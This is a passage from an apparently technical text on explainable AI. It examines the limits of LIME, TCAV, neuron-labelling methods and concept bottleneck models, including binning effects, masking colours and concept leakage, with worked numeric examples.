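LIME can show or hide each region of a photograph, so a photograph with 11 regions has 2¹¹ = 2,048 variants, and the explanation can draw only on the classifier's outputs for those. If one region contains a dog's eye and a piece of fence, no variant shows one without the other, so the explanation cannot distinguish a network that uses the eye from one that uses the fence. Smaller regions would solve this problem, but not others. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone belongs to the whole picture, so no list of regions can explain the label.

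Binning discards the order of the values within each bin. Garreau and von Luxburg show that any two cases in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random variation in the sampling. Coding each value as 1 if it falls in the same bin as the explained case, and 0 otherwise, discards more information. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, give the example of a feature with bin edges at 40 and 80 and a case with the value 70. Values of 10 and 90 both get a 0, although they lie on opposite sides of the case. Two features with four bins each make 16 cells, but the codes distinguish only four groups.

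Binning a feature can make its effect disappear from the explanation. Suppose a model's output is x, and x is spread evenly between −10 and 10. The coefficient is the average output in the case's own bin minus the average in the other bins. With four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. A case at x = 1 gets a coefficient of 2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.33, and a case at x = −1 gets −3.33. With five bins, both cases fall in the middle bin. That bin averages 0 and the other four together average 0, so the coefficient is 0. In a similar experiment by Garreau and von Luxburg on a linear model with ten features, changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

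The coefficient compares one range of values with the rest. A reader who takes it for the slope, which is 1 everywhere, will therefore be misled. Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), noted that binning breaks the obvious link between LIME's output and the gradient of the function. But it also showed that, for a linear model, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's own, with a multiplier that depends on the bin, and that features the model ignores get a coefficient of zero.

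The linear surrogate causes a separate loss, because it cannot express joint effects. Suppose a dog's ears are in two different regions. One network outputs 1 if at least one ear is visible, and another only if both are. If each ear appears in half of the variants, independently of the other, and all variants count equally, both ears get a coefficient of 1/2 for both networks. Yet painting over one ear in the original photograph leaves the first network's output at 1 and changes the second's from 1 to 0. The two surrogates differ only in their constant term, which users don't normally look at. (For a network that wants exactly one ear, the exclusive-or rule again, both coefficients are zero.)

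The coefficients also depend on how often each ear appears in the variants. If each ear appeared in only a quarter of them, the coefficients would be 3/4 for the first network and 1/4 for the second. Tabular LIME also puts a feature in the case's own bin a quarter of the time by default. Sokol and Flach derive a general formula for two features, in which the coefficients depend on the number of samples in each merged cell. They warn that someone could manipulate an explanation by changing only the sample.

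### A bin edge in the wrong place

A third bank's classifier outputs 1 (refuse) for everyone under 25 and 0 (approve) for everyone else. The quartiles of the bank's applicants' ages are 33, 45 and 57, so LIME's lowest bin covers everyone up to 33. Suppose one in five of the ages LIME samples from this bin is under 25.

The bank refuses an applicant of 23, and she asks why. When all variants count equally, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for p bins is

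coefficient = p/(p − 1) × (average output in her bin − average output overall).

The average output is 0.2 in her bin and 0.05 overall, so the coefficient is 4/3 × 0.15 = 0.2. The explanation is that being 33 or younger raised the output by 0.2, which sounds like a mild disadvantage even though her age alone decided the outcome. A 30-year-old applicant, whom the bank approves, gets the same explanation. If the bin edge were at 25 instead of 33, her coefficient would be 1.

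Because of this error, the applicant might conclude that she should wait eleven years, until she is 34, even though two years would be enough.

Whether an analyst notices the problem depends on how they measure fidelity, the agreement between the surrogate and the classifier. The surrogate outputs 0.2 for the lowest bin and 0 for the others. All its errors are in the lowest bin, so its mean squared error is 1/4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04. The classifier's outputs have a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the surrogate's R² is only 0.16. But if the analyst converts the surrogate's outputs into decisions with a threshold of 0.5, the surrogate approves everyone and agrees with the classifier on 95% of the samples. Reporting only the 95% would make the surrogate seem to explain the bank's refusals very well, although it never predicts one.

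The 0.04 is the average variance of the classifier's output within cells. It is the grouping loss with the classifier's output in place of the true probability. One can therefore measure the size of the vocabulary limit, just as one can for the input limit.

Sokol and Flach use measures of this kind to compare ways of choosing the bins. They recommend replacing quartiles, which depend only on how the data are spread, with the cells of a decision tree fitted to the classifier's outputs. For the third bank, a tree would put its first edge at about 25. On Boston house price data, outcomes were more uniform within 80 tree cells than within 441 quartile cells. On diabetes data, 224 tree cells did better than 428 quartile cells. Some of this advantage was guaranteed, because the trees were fitted to the same outcomes used to score them. The outcomes also came from the data sets rather than a trained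 classifier, so the comparison shows that trees find useful edges but not how much they would improve a real explanation.

The code merges all the quartile-style bins that don't contain the explained case, so the edges that matter most are the two on either side of that case. Sokol and Flach conclude that using more than three bins per feature may bring no benefit unless the method also changes how it merges them.

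### Painting over part of a picture

A text classifier can process a sentence with a word missing, but an image network needs a value for every pixel. To switch a region off, LIME has to replace its pixels with other values, so the region's coefficient measures the effect of the replacement as well as the loss of the original.

Sokol and Flach show how much this matters with a photograph of a husky in the snow. An image network classified it as "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 84%. They divided the photograph into 11 regions and hid all but one of them in three ways.

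| Colour used to hide ten of the 11 regions | Probability of "Eskimo dog" | Drop from 84% |
|---|---|---|
| The average colour of each region | 78% | 6 points |
| A random colour for each region | 56% | 28 points |
| Black | 15% | 69 points |

A linear surrogate that matched the network on the full photograph and on the version with one region left would have to divide the drop among the ten hidden regions. Their coefficients would add up to 0.06 if the hidden regions were filled with average colours and 0.69 if they were filled with black, even though the network and the photograph are the same. The regions look unimportant with average colours because this fill doesn't really remove them; it turns the picture into a blurred mosaic that the network still recognises.

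The same thing happened in a larger test on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. Sokol and Flach divided each photograph into 5 to 40 regions and tried 11 ways of colouring them. Average colours hid the least information, and the other ways gave similar results to one another. The gap widened with more regions, because a small region is often nearly uniform, and its average colour then looks much like the original. Using smaller regions to capture more detail therefore makes average colours less effective at hiding information.

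Black did well in this test, but no colour is neutral for every picture. White would be a poor choice for the husky because the background is already white, and a blue patch might suggest sky or water. Sokol and Flach advise checking the choice of colour for each data set and sometimes for each image.

Sokol and Flach also question a well-known experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Ribeiro's team asked 27 graduate students how the classifier worked. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. Sokol and Flach object that filling a snowy region with its average colour leaves an off-white patch that still looks like snow, so LIME might not detect the effect of removing it.

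The objection is weaker against this experiment than against LIME in general. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the hidden regions as greyed out, not filled with their average colour. Even if they did use average colours, this would have made the snow look less important than it was, and nearly all the students found it anyway. The objection is more worrying when an analyst uses average colours, gets a small coefficient for the background, and concludes that the classifier ignores it.

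### Testing for a named concept

LIME shows which regions of a picture mattered without naming what in them mattered, so the reader has to guess whether it was the colour, the texture or the object. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures whether a network's output for a class, such as "zebra", is sensitive to a concept named in advance, such as "striped".

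The analyst first collects images that show the concept, such as stripes, and random images for contrast. She runs them through the network and records the activity of each unit in one layer, which makes each image a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Then she fits a linear boundary between the striped images and the random ones. The *concept activation vector* v is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

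Next she takes images of zebras. For each, she calculates how quickly the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activity in the layer moved slightly in the direction v. This rate is the *directional derivative*:

S(x) = (gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activity) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose the layer has only two units, one responding to stripes and the other to grass. The gradient is (2, −1) for 70 of 100 zebra images and (−1, 1) for the other 30. If v is (0.8, 0.6), S is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 for the 70 images and −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 for the 30. S is positive for 70 of the 100 images, so the TCAV score is 0.7, which means stripes usually push the network towards "zebra".

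The score depends only on the sign of S, not its size. If S were 0.001 for every image, the score would be 1, even though the concept would hardly affect the output. A meaningless vector can also get a high score by luck, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random images and disregard any concept whose scores don't differ reliably from chance.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also tests its method, TCAV, on networks for which the right answer was roughly known. The networks were trained on pictures with a class name written in the image, and the proportion of wrong names varied between networks. Testing them on pictures without captions then showed how far each had relied on the captions. The TCAV scores broadly agreed with the results. People who saw heat maps for the same networks did little better than chance at picking the more important concept. In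 this case, a coarser vocabulary of named concepts was more useful to readers than a finer one made of pixels.

A doctor could choose a concept years after the network was trained, even if it was neither a feature the network received nor a label in its training data, as long as she had example images. But TCAV gives one score for each concept on the analyst's list, and only for those. For example, an analyst might test one of the networks that detected a collapsed lung from the chest drain, using the concepts "collapsed lung", "fluid" and "enlarged heart". The drain could not appear in the results, because nobody had collected images of drains.

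The results also wouldn't show that a concept was missing, because TCAV scores are not shares of a total and so don't indicate how much of the output depends on other concepts. The missing concept might even raise the score of one on the list. If most of the example images of collapsed lungs also contained a drain, the vector for "collapsed lung" would point partly towards drains. The network could then get a high score for "collapsed lung" because it responds to drains.

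### Which examples, which concepts and how many

The score for the two-unit network also depends heavily on the example images. Suppose the analyst had taken them from a collection in which most striped things stand on grass. The boundary would tilt, and v might become (0.28, 0.96). S would then be 0.56 − 0.96 = −0.4 for the 70 zebra images and −0.28 + 0.96 = 0.68 for the other 30. The score would fall from 0.7 to 0.3, and stripes would seem to count against "zebra", though the network is the same.

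In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) explained the same scene classifier with two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal, and got very different explanations. They concluded that an explanation may not hold outside the collection used to produce it. If that collection differs from the images the classifier will run on, the explanation may describe behaviour that the classifier's users never see.

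Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts in such collections are often harder for a network to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. If even a network trained to find pillows misses half of them, then "it saw a pillow" is a doubtful explanation for a classifier that recognises nearly every bedroom. They recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. This makes false explanations less likely but shrinks the vocabulary. A network may have learned a rough version of a difficult concept, such as "something pale and soft at the end of a bed", which the analyst could not describe with the restricted list.

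They then studied how many concepts people can handle. Existing methods used hundreds or even thousands, but the studies suggested that explanations become much less useful to people beyond 32. This limits readers more than it limits what a vocabulary can express, since 32 yes/no concepts can in principle distinguish 2³², or more than four billion, kinds of image. The difficulty is choosing the right 32, and an analyst who has to choose before studying the classifier will mostly choose what she already expects.

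### Letting the user add concepts

One response is to let a computer label the concepts, so that adding one to the list takes almost no work. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) does this for explanations of single units, or *neurons*, in image networks. Such explanations match where in an image a neuron is active with where a concept appears. They may combine concepts with "and", "or" and "and not", so a neuron might be described as "(cat and white) or dog".

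Earlier methods of this type needed people to outline every concept in every image. Few data sets have such outlines, and explanations could not include any concept the annotators had left out. La Rosa and Gilpin instead ask the user for a list of words. A segmentation model, which divides an image into labelled areas, then marks where each word applies. The user can include words at several levels of detail, such as objects, parts and colours, and can change the list after seeing the first explanations.

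They tested this on 512 neurons in a network that classifies scenes. They divided each neuron's activity into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for the best description of each range using at most three concepts. To score a match, they took the area where the neuron's activity is in that range and the description applies, and divided it by the area where at least one of the two is true, so a perfect match scores 1.

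| Range of activity | Overlap, human outlines | Overlap, generated outlines | Share of activity covered, human outlines | Share of activity covered, generated outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.219 | 0.212 | 35% | 33% |
| Strongest | 0.070 | 0.079 | 18% | 21% |

The generated outlines did about as well as the human ones, as they must if the method is to work without annotators. But La Rosa and Gilpin gave the segmentation model the annotators' own list of concepts, so this comparison tests the outlines, not the benefit of a larger vocabulary.

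With either kind of outline, about four-fifths of the strongest activity lies outside the areas that the best description covers. Longer descriptions or other words might cover more, or the neurons may not correspond closely to anything with a name. Readers of a published label such as "bed or pillow" would not know this unless the coverage appeared next to it.

The vocabulary is open because users can add any word, but they still have to think of it. The segmentation model assigns each pixel to the most likely concept on the list, so if "zebra" isn't there, it labels a zebra's pixels as something else, perhaps "horse". The user might notice the odd result and add "zebra", which a fixed list would not allow. The method also measures only where a neuron is active. A good match doesn't show that the network's output depends on that neuron, so it is not yet a faithful explanation of the output.

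### A surrogate that has to be revised

The methods described so far produce an explanation once and do not revise it if later cases contradict it. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose treating a surrogate more like a scientific theory. They borrow from constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a theory should agree with everything observed but need not be true about what nobody can observe. A surrogate can meet this standard without describing the classifier's hidden workings.

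Müller and colleagues set three conditions for a surrogate. It must reproduce the classifier's output on every case recorded so far. The people who maintain it must commit in advance to a procedure for revising it when a new case contradicts it. They must also document their assumptions, choices and revisions so that an outsider can check them.

Suppose the people maintaining a surrogate for the third bank start with the rule "refuse anyone aged 33 or younger", based on a refused applicant of 23 and an approved one of 40. Then the bank approves someone aged 30. Under the usual standard, the surrogate would lose a little fidelity and stay in use, but under this one it has failed, and they must move the cutoff to somewhere between 23 and 30. A refusal at 24 and an approval at 26 would narrow that range to between 24 and 26.

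This works only if the vocabulary can express the revision. If the surrogate could refer only to "33 or younger" and "over 33", no rule could fit both the 23-year-old applicant and the 30-year-old. Müller and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring each recorded observation to include the inputs the classifier used. The surrogate may still summarise these inputs, but the detail is available when a summary fails.

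A list of every past case and its output would agree perfectly with the record, so the value of the proposal depends on keeping the surrogate short enough to read as the record grows. Müller and colleagues treat compactness as a practical reason for preferring one adequate surrogate to another, and they built a rule-based surrogate of this kind for a neural network on one tabular task. They also assume that the classifier doesn't change. A bank that retrained its model every month would have to start a new record each time or work out which old cases still held.

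### When leaving things out is acceptable

A complete explanation would be the classifier itself, which the reader could not follow. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this and aim for a surrogate that is accurate near the explained case. Sokol and Flach criticise the default bins but defend binning in principle, because people often need simplified data and a good set of bins discards only redundant information. For the third bank, the two bins "under 25" and "25 or over" remove nearly all the detail about an applicant's age without losing any information about how the classifier uses it.

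Incomplete explanations can also be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One relied heavily on accidents of the data, such as the word "Posting" in the header. It scored 94.0% on test messages from the same source but only 57.3% on web pages collected separately. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. People recruited online who were not machine learning experts saw at most six words of explanation for each of a few messages. Most picked the second classifier, which did better on the web pages despite its lower test accuracy.

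Six words were enough there because the fault was in the words. The explanations were short, but their terms were as fine-grained as the classifier's features, so a longer list could have supplied anything missing. When an explanation uses coarse bins or regions, however, making it longer doesn't restore distinctions that those terms cannot express.

The harm an omission does therefore depends largely on its size and on whether the reader knows about it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the surrogate's error on the variants and showing it to the user. This can work well for tables, because tabular LIME samples exact values inside each bin. A threshold at 25 inside a bin that ends at 33 then adds to the measured error, and the reader can see from the R² of 0.16 that the surrogate fits poorly.

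For images, the same check can fail completely. The variants only switch whole regions on or off. Suppose the "retro" classifier outputs 1 for a sepia photograph and still does so when some regions are grey. A surrogate consisting only of the constant 1 then has zero error, so it counts as perfectly faithful by this measure even though it gives no reason for the label.

A better check holds the description fixed, varies everything else, and measures how often the decision differs. In the third bank's lowest bin, two applicants drawn at random get different decisions 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. A customer could understand that figure, and a bank that printed it beside "33 or younger" would be admitting that the age range alone doesn't determine the decision. An auditor can calculate this rate for any bins, because she can draw as many ages as she likes.

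For photographs, an analyst has to think of what to vary. One who tries only cropping and rotation will miss the classifier's dependence on sepia, which changing the colour would reveal. A growing record of real cases, like the one Müller and colleagues propose, could help because it may include a contradiction that nobody planned to look for.

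## Classifiers that must predict through named concepts

An analyst using LIME or TCAV chooses the terms of an explanation after the classifier is trained, and the classifier may rely on distinctions that those terms cannot express. A designer can instead build named concepts into the classifier, so that it must score an image for those concepts before predicting a label.

### From image to concepts to label

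*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard version of this design. A *concept bottleneck model* has two parts. The first, g, takes an image x and outputs a score for each of a fixed list of concepts, such as "bone spurs". The second, f, predicts the label from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Training requires images for which people have recorded both the concepts and the label, but the finished model needs only the image.

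The list of concepts is therefore both the feature representation for f and the explanation vocabulary. If the design works as intended, anyone who knows the scores and f knows everything that determined the label, so the vocabulary limit disappears for f. The input limit remains, because f cannot use anything the list leaves out. The explanation also doesn't cover how g computes the scores from the pixels, since g is an ordinary neural network.

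Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts:

- In *independent* training, g learns to predict the concepts from images, and f learns to predict the label from the true concept values. The two parts meet only when someone uses the model.
- In *sequential* training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores.
- In *joint* training, both parts learn at once by minimising the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts. A small λ puts the label first.

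A user can also overrule a score. If a radiologist sees that a "bone spur" is only a smudge on the X-ray, she replaces its score with a number that stands for "absent", and f recomputes the severity. That number is usually the 5th percentile of the scores the model has given, and the 95th percentile stands for "present" (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*). Koh and colleagues stress that such a correction changes a value inside the model, not the patient's knee. Correcting a wrong score for swelling would improve the prediction even if swelling predicted arthritis without causing it.

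### First results on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. They also tested it on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, using ten concepts that radiologists had scored. The label for the X-rays was a slightly simplified Kellgren–Lawrence grade, not pain.

| Model | Error on the knee grade (root mean square) | Share of birds misclassified |
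|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, and it reduced accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points on the bird task. This mattered in 2020 because ordinary networks had overtaken earlier models of this type, and many researchers assumed that predicting through concepts meant lower accuracy. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong. When Koh and colleagues used a linear rule to read the same concepts from an ordinary network's internal activity, they got 9% wrong. This is a reason for caution about methods such as TCAV, which depend on a network having learned a concept without being trained to.

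They also simulated an expert correcting the concepts and found that accuracy rose well above the ordinary network's. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, makes it easier to see what such corrections depend on. It uses generated pictures of fictional robots whose type depends on their body parts through a known rule. When the list included all seven concepts in the rule, a concept bottleneck model classified 84.5% of the robots correctly, against 88% for an ordinary network. Correcting at most one concept per robot raised its accuracy to 91.8%, and correcting every concept added almost nothing more.

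Those corrections were always true. A simulated expert that was right 80% of the time raised accuracy to 88.6% with one correction per robot, but only to 86.0% when it went through the whole list, because it introduced errors where the model had been right. A language model that was also right about 80% of the time did not improve accuracy. Most of its errors were about whether the robot had knees, the concept that the detectors also got wrong most often.

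### Complete and incomplete lists

A bottleneck model can match an ordinary network only if the concepts contain what the label depends on. A list is *complete* if

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0,

meaning that once the concepts C are known, the image X has almost no further information about the label Y. If the concepts are themselves visible in the image, this is the second term from the data-processing inequality, with the concepts as the feature representation.

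*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of classifying reptiles without the concept "scales". Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of photographs of lizards, snakes, newts and frogs, and the only concepts available are "four legs" and "long body".

| Animal | Four legs | Long body | Scales (not on the list) | Reptile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
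| Lizard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Snake | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newt | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Frog | Yes | No | No | No |

Lizards and newts fall into the same cell, so the best possible classifier gets half of them wrong and classifies 75% of all the photographs correctly. The label has one bit of entropy. The two concepts leave half a bit of uncertainty on average, and the photograph would remove it, so I(Y; X | C) = 0.5 bits. Adding "scales" to the list of concepts reduces this to zero.

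Yeh, Kim and colleagues proposed a score for completeness in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which they apply to networks that have already been trained. Its main term is

highest accuracy, over all functions t, of h(t(c(x))),

where c(x) stands for the concept values, t translates them back into the activity of one of the network's layers, and h is the rest of the network. It shows how well the network could still do if the concepts were all it had. The other terms in the score don't depend on the concepts.

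For one yes/no concept and a classifier that outputs 1 or −1, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) reduces the main term to one half plus half the average absolute value of the mean output in each cell. For a reptile classifier that is always right, the mean output is 1/3 for the three animals with long bodies and −1 for frogs, so "long body" scores 1/2 + 1/2 × (3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1) = 3/4. "Four legs" also scores 3/4, as do the two concepts together. Yet adding the second concept lowers the uncertainty about the label from 0.69 to 0.5 bits, so a measure based on accuracy misses some of what that concept adds, as in the example with the two bars.

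Yeh and colleagues also use Shapley values, the method used earlier to divide a prediction among features, to divide the completeness of a list among its concepts. Guessing scores 1/2 here, so the two concepts share a gain of 1/4 and get 1/8 each. Adding "scales" to the list raises the gain to 1/2, and "scales" gets 1/3 while the other two get 1/12 each. The shares for the shorter list don't show what is missing, though a total well below the network's own accuracy would show that something is missing.

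Both concept lists in the original experiments were close to complete. Radiologists use the ten knee concepts to assign the grade. For the birds, Koh and colleagues gave every member of a species the same concept values, so if most crows in the data had black wings, all crows were labeled as having them, and each species had its own profile. The success of those models is therefore little evidence of how well such models work when the list is less complete. The knee concepts might be far from complete for predicting pain, since radiologists' scores missed some of what Pierson and colleagues' network used to predict it.

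Sudoku is one of the few tasks with a list of concepts that is complete by definition, because a board is valid if all 27 rows, columns and blocks contain each digit once. Skirzyński and colleagues tested several models on images of boards, letting them decline to judge some boards but requiring 99% accuracy on the rest. The bottleneck model could judge 80% of the boards at that accuracy, and an ordinary network less than 3%.

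### How a score can carry more than its name

Suppose a jointly trained model has to pick out reptiles, and its scores for "long body" are 0.97 for lizards and snakes, 0.83 for newts and 0.05 for frogs. If a score above 0.5 counts as "yes", the model is right about the length of every body. But f can classify every photograph correctly by predicting "reptile" whenever the score exceeds 0.9, even though the listed concepts allow at most 75% accuracy. The difference between 0.83 and 0.97 encodes whether the animal has scales. Information that the concept scores carry but the named concepts don't contain is called *leakage*.

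Joint training rewards leaking. If the model scored newts at 0.97 as well, f would be left with half a bit of uncertainty about the label. Lowering their score to 0.83 can remove that uncertainty, and it raises the average error on the concept by only about 0.06 bits (measured by the logarithm of the probability given to the truth). Leaking therefore lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 9. Koh and colleagues used 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. Raising λ may not prevent leaking, because the model could score newts at 0.96 and f could put a larger weight on the difference.

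The explanation for classifying a lizard as a reptile would be that the model detected a long body. The lizard does have one, but this doesn't explain the output, since the model also detected the newt's long body and didn't classify it as a reptile. An expert can also make a correct prediction wrong by confirming a concept the model had already detected. If she confirms that a newt has a long body, the usual procedure replaces its score of 0.83 with the 95th percentile, 0.97, and the model then classifies the newt as a reptile.

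### Demonstrations of leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues looked for leakage by training knee models with a single concept. They compared each model with an "oracle" that predicted the grade from the radiologist's true value for that concept. A model that passes on only the concept should not predict the grade better than its oracle.

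| Model | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle with true values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

For the tenth concept, the oracle's error was 0.80 and the joint model's was 0.44, nearly as low as with the full list. The joint model had evidently turned its one score into an estimate of the grade, whichever concept the score was named after. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only safe method of the three. They describe the sequential models as similar to the oracle, but those models had slightly lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, so some leakage may occur even when g never learns from the label.

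With all ten concepts, the oracle makes far fewer errors than the models, which confirms that the list nearly determines the grade and that most of the models' errors come from detecting the concepts in the X-rays. Comparing errors therefore would not reveal leakage in the full model, because a model with poor detectors can leak and still do worse than the oracle.

Margeloiu and colleagues also made heat maps for the birds and found that the score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird. This is weaker evidence, because they suspect that such maps may not suit these models, and because g could predict the bird labels well by using the whole bird. If all crows are labelled as having black wings, even in photographs that hide the wings, g can get the concept right by recognising a crow. A more direct test is to cover the relevant part. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations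 of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reports that when researchers did this, models still gave definite scores to concepts that were completely hidden.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues used a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even from the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true answer to both was always "no" and gave no information about the label. The model's continuous scores for these concepts still predicted the label better than yes/no versions did. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so even very low scores can indicate which digit is in the image.

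*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) repeats the demonstration on other artificial data whose concepts are uninformative by design. Accuracy was high with continuous scores, but rounding them to "yes" or "no" reduced it to about 50%, which is chance.

Rounding removes much of the leakage but not necessarily all of it. If a detector often misses the long bodies of newts under water but rarely misses those of lizards, its errors still help to separate the two after rounding. Mahinpei and colleagues suspect that leakage may always be a problem for these models, whatever form the scores take. (Sinha and Zhang's survey credits them with finding that yes/no scores leak more than continuous ones, but Mahinpei and colleagues wrote the reverse.) Mahinpei and colleagues also suggest that if continuous scores predict the label better than rounded ones, the list of concepts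 may be a bad fit for the task, and a designer should look for others.

### Measuring leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the Bayes-optimal classifier for the true concepts, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. The leaky reptile model scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The measure is easy to understand, but a score of zero doesn't prove that nothing leaks, as the knee models with ten concepts show.

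Other measures look at the scores themselves. Writing Ĉᵢ for the model's score for concept i and Cᵢ for its true value, there is *task leakage* if

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

and *inter-concept leakage* if

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) for some other concept j.

Whether an animal has a long body gives 0.31 bits of information about whether it is a reptile. The leaky score gives 1 bit, so the task leakage is 0.69 bits. The score also gives too much information about legs (0.31 bits, compared with 0.12 from the true concept), because it identifies newts, which have four legs.

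Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, build on these ideas to define two scores, one for leakage between concepts and the task and one for leakage between concepts. They apply the scores to concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a long list of numbers instead of the single number used in the original design. These models are meant to pass on extra information about the label, but Parisini and colleagues found that the models also leak information about other concepts. Outside toy examples, researchers can only estimate leakage, and estimating it gets harder as the lists grow.

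Skirzyński and colleagues test a model without estimating information, by rounding each of its concept scores to "yes" or "no" and entering the results as if they were a user's corrections. This doesn't change any concept's yes-or-no value, so a model that uses only the concepts should do about as well as before.

They ran this test because true corrections had lowered accuracy when software chose or labelled the concepts. When an image-and-text network labelled the concepts, the bottleneck model classified 71.9% of the robots correctly before any correction and 53.6% after a user had corrected every concept. When a language model wrote the concepts, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Entering the models' own answers lowered accuracy by similar amounts, so most of the loss came from erasing the information in the exact scores. With concepts that human annotators might list, true corrections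 raised accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%.

### Random phrases as concepts

Many recent models use CLIP to avoid the need for concept labels. CLIP is a pretrained network that turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, and gives similar embeddings to images and phrases that match. The score for a concept is the similarity between the image's embedding and the embedding of the phrase that names it. A linear model then predicts the label from these scores.

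Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, analyse what happens if the phrases have nothing to do with the task. An embedding with only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, is enough to show the problem. Suppose the embedding of "doorbell" is (1, 0) and that of "Tuesday" is (0.6, 0.8). An image's scores are then

s₁ = z₁ and s₂ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂.

If cats are the images with z₂ above 0.5, a linear model can identify them exactly with the rule s₂ − 0.6s₁ > 0.4. The explanation for a cat image is then its high similarity to "Tuesday" (s₂) and low similarity to "doorbell" (s₁), although neither concept is related to cats.

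The same is true in higher dimensions. If an embedding has d dimensions, and there are d phrases whose embeddings are not weighted sums of one another, then solving linear equations recovers the embedding from the scores. Any linear rule for the embedding therefore has an equivalent linear rule for the scores. Wang and Paschke prove that if a linear model can separate the classes using the embeddings, it can very probably also separate them using random concepts, provided the number of concepts is of the same order as the number of dimensions.

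Their embeddings had 512 numbers, but in practice 64 random dictionary phrases were enough for a model to classify about 90% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They also compared random phrases with an equal number written for the task by a language model and selected by an algorithm called LaBo.

| Images | Number of phrases | Random phrases | Chosen phrases | Embedding without concepts |
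|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| Human actions (UCF-101) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| Birds | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |

On the first three collections, replacing meaningless phrases with relevant ones raised accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. A model with sensible concept names and 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore almost no evidence that the named concepts are responsible for that accuracy, though they may still contribute. On the bird collection, the chosen phrases raised accuracy by 13 points, so something about their meaning or selection helped.

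The proof concerns continuous scores that come from one shared embedding. A detector that learned "bone spur" from radiologists' labels is connected to its name differently, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it. But the experiment suggests an easy control for any model with generated concepts, which is to report its accuracy next to that of a model with random concepts.

Wang and Paschke try to reduce the leakage by arranging the concepts in a tree. An early step might use a few concepts to separate animals from vehicles, and later steps would use others to separate cats from dogs. On CIFAR-10, the tree used about 7 concepts per prediction instead of 57 and was just as accurate (91.6%). Random phrases reached only 76.5%, though that is still high for meaningless phrases. The flat model's explanation for a cat included "vehicle body paint", which the tree prevents. But the tree's explanations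 sometimes included concepts that weren't in the picture, such as "orange streaks" for a kingfisher that had none.

### Whether to remove leakage

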